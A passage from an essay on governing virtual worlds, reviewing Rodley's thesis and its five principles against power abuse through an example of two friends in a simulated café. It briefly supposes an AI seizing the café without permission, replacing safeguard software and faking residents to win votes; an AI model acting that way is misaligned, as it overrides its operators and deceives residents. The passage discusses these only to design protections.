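A fine also works only if whoever controls the world cares about losing money. If an AI took over the café without the company's permission, the company would still be legally responsible for the systems it provides. This liability would encourage the company to secure its servers but wouldn't deter the AI. An uploaded Alice would be in an even worse position. Article 50 protects "natural persons", and no court has decided whether she is one. Even if she were, she would have to send any complaint through the controller's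 computer.

### Rules for a world people live in

People who might spend their whole lives in a virtual world would need some control over whoever ran it, as well as a right to a label. Rodley (2025), in *The Virtual Society*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, argues that such a life could be good and proposes five design principles to protect it from abuses of power.

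Rodley builds on David Chalmers's argument that virtual worlds can be real places. The people in Rodley's society know that their surroundings are simulated, share them with other human beings and can leave when they like. Nozick's experience machine has none of these features. Rodley therefore argues that deception isn't essential to virtual life. This is right about the place, but Alice could know that the café is simulated and still be wrong about whether Ben, or anyone else there, is human.

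Chalmers expects that people in virtual worlds will demand and create fairer ones. Rodley finds this unhelpful, because some existing worlds are far from fair. Rodley's example is Decentraland, which has a user-led government in which residents can vote. Rodley cites a report by Folding Ideas that this government had no real authority, while a committee that was meant to have little discretion answered to nobody.

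Rodley's first principle is to reduce people's motives for seeking and abusing power. In the café, this could mean that the company earns the same amount however long Alice stays, so it gains nothing by giving her a more entertaining Ben. This principle would be harder to apply to an AI, whose motives might have nothing to do with money.

The second is safeguards that nobody can change. A permanent rule that only Ben's voice can come from Ben's avatar would keep out hijackers, but it would also preserve its designers' mistakes. If Ben lost the ability to speak, he might want to use a synthetic version of his old voice, which the EU's guidelines sensibly exempt from marking. A rule that blocked every artificial voice would silence him. Whoever runs the computers that store the rule, whether a person or an AI, may also be able to replace the software.

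Rodley's third principle is to divide power among numerous stakeholders within a system of government. Suppose five independent organisations must all approve any change to how the world handles voices, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that all five are corrupt is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. That protection depends on their independence. If all five rely on the same AI to review changes, a single fault could get a harmful change past all of them. Elections have a similar weakness, since a controller that can invent guests could have them vote. In a world with 1,000 real residents, it would need 1,001 false ones to win every vote.

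The fourth principle combines transparency with privacy, which can conflict. An auditor checking whether Alice hears what Ben says has to listen to both. The friends could reduce the intrusion by giving the auditor only a few minutes of their own recordings.

The last principle is to prepare emergency measures. Rodley points out that a virtual community, unlike a physical town, depends on its servers. Neighbours in a town can still meet during a power cut, but if the servers and their backups fail, everyone in the virtual community is cut off. Switching off a corrupt world would inconvenience Alice if she were using a headset, but she could phone Ben afterwards. If she were uploaded, it would switch her off too, unless someone had prepared another computer for her to run on.

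Some philosophers think it is too early for such proposals. Rodley quotes Lassiter and Kagan, who dismiss much of Chalmers's discussion of perfect virtual reality as speculative futurism and would rather study the imperfect kind that exists. Rodley replies that city planners in the 1890s might have made streets safer if they had imagined a world full of cars. The comparison is fair, although those planners would also have had to guess correctly which inventions would succeed. The principles about divided power and fixed safeguards don't require much guessing, because companies already run virtual worlds where one owner controls everything visitors see and hear.
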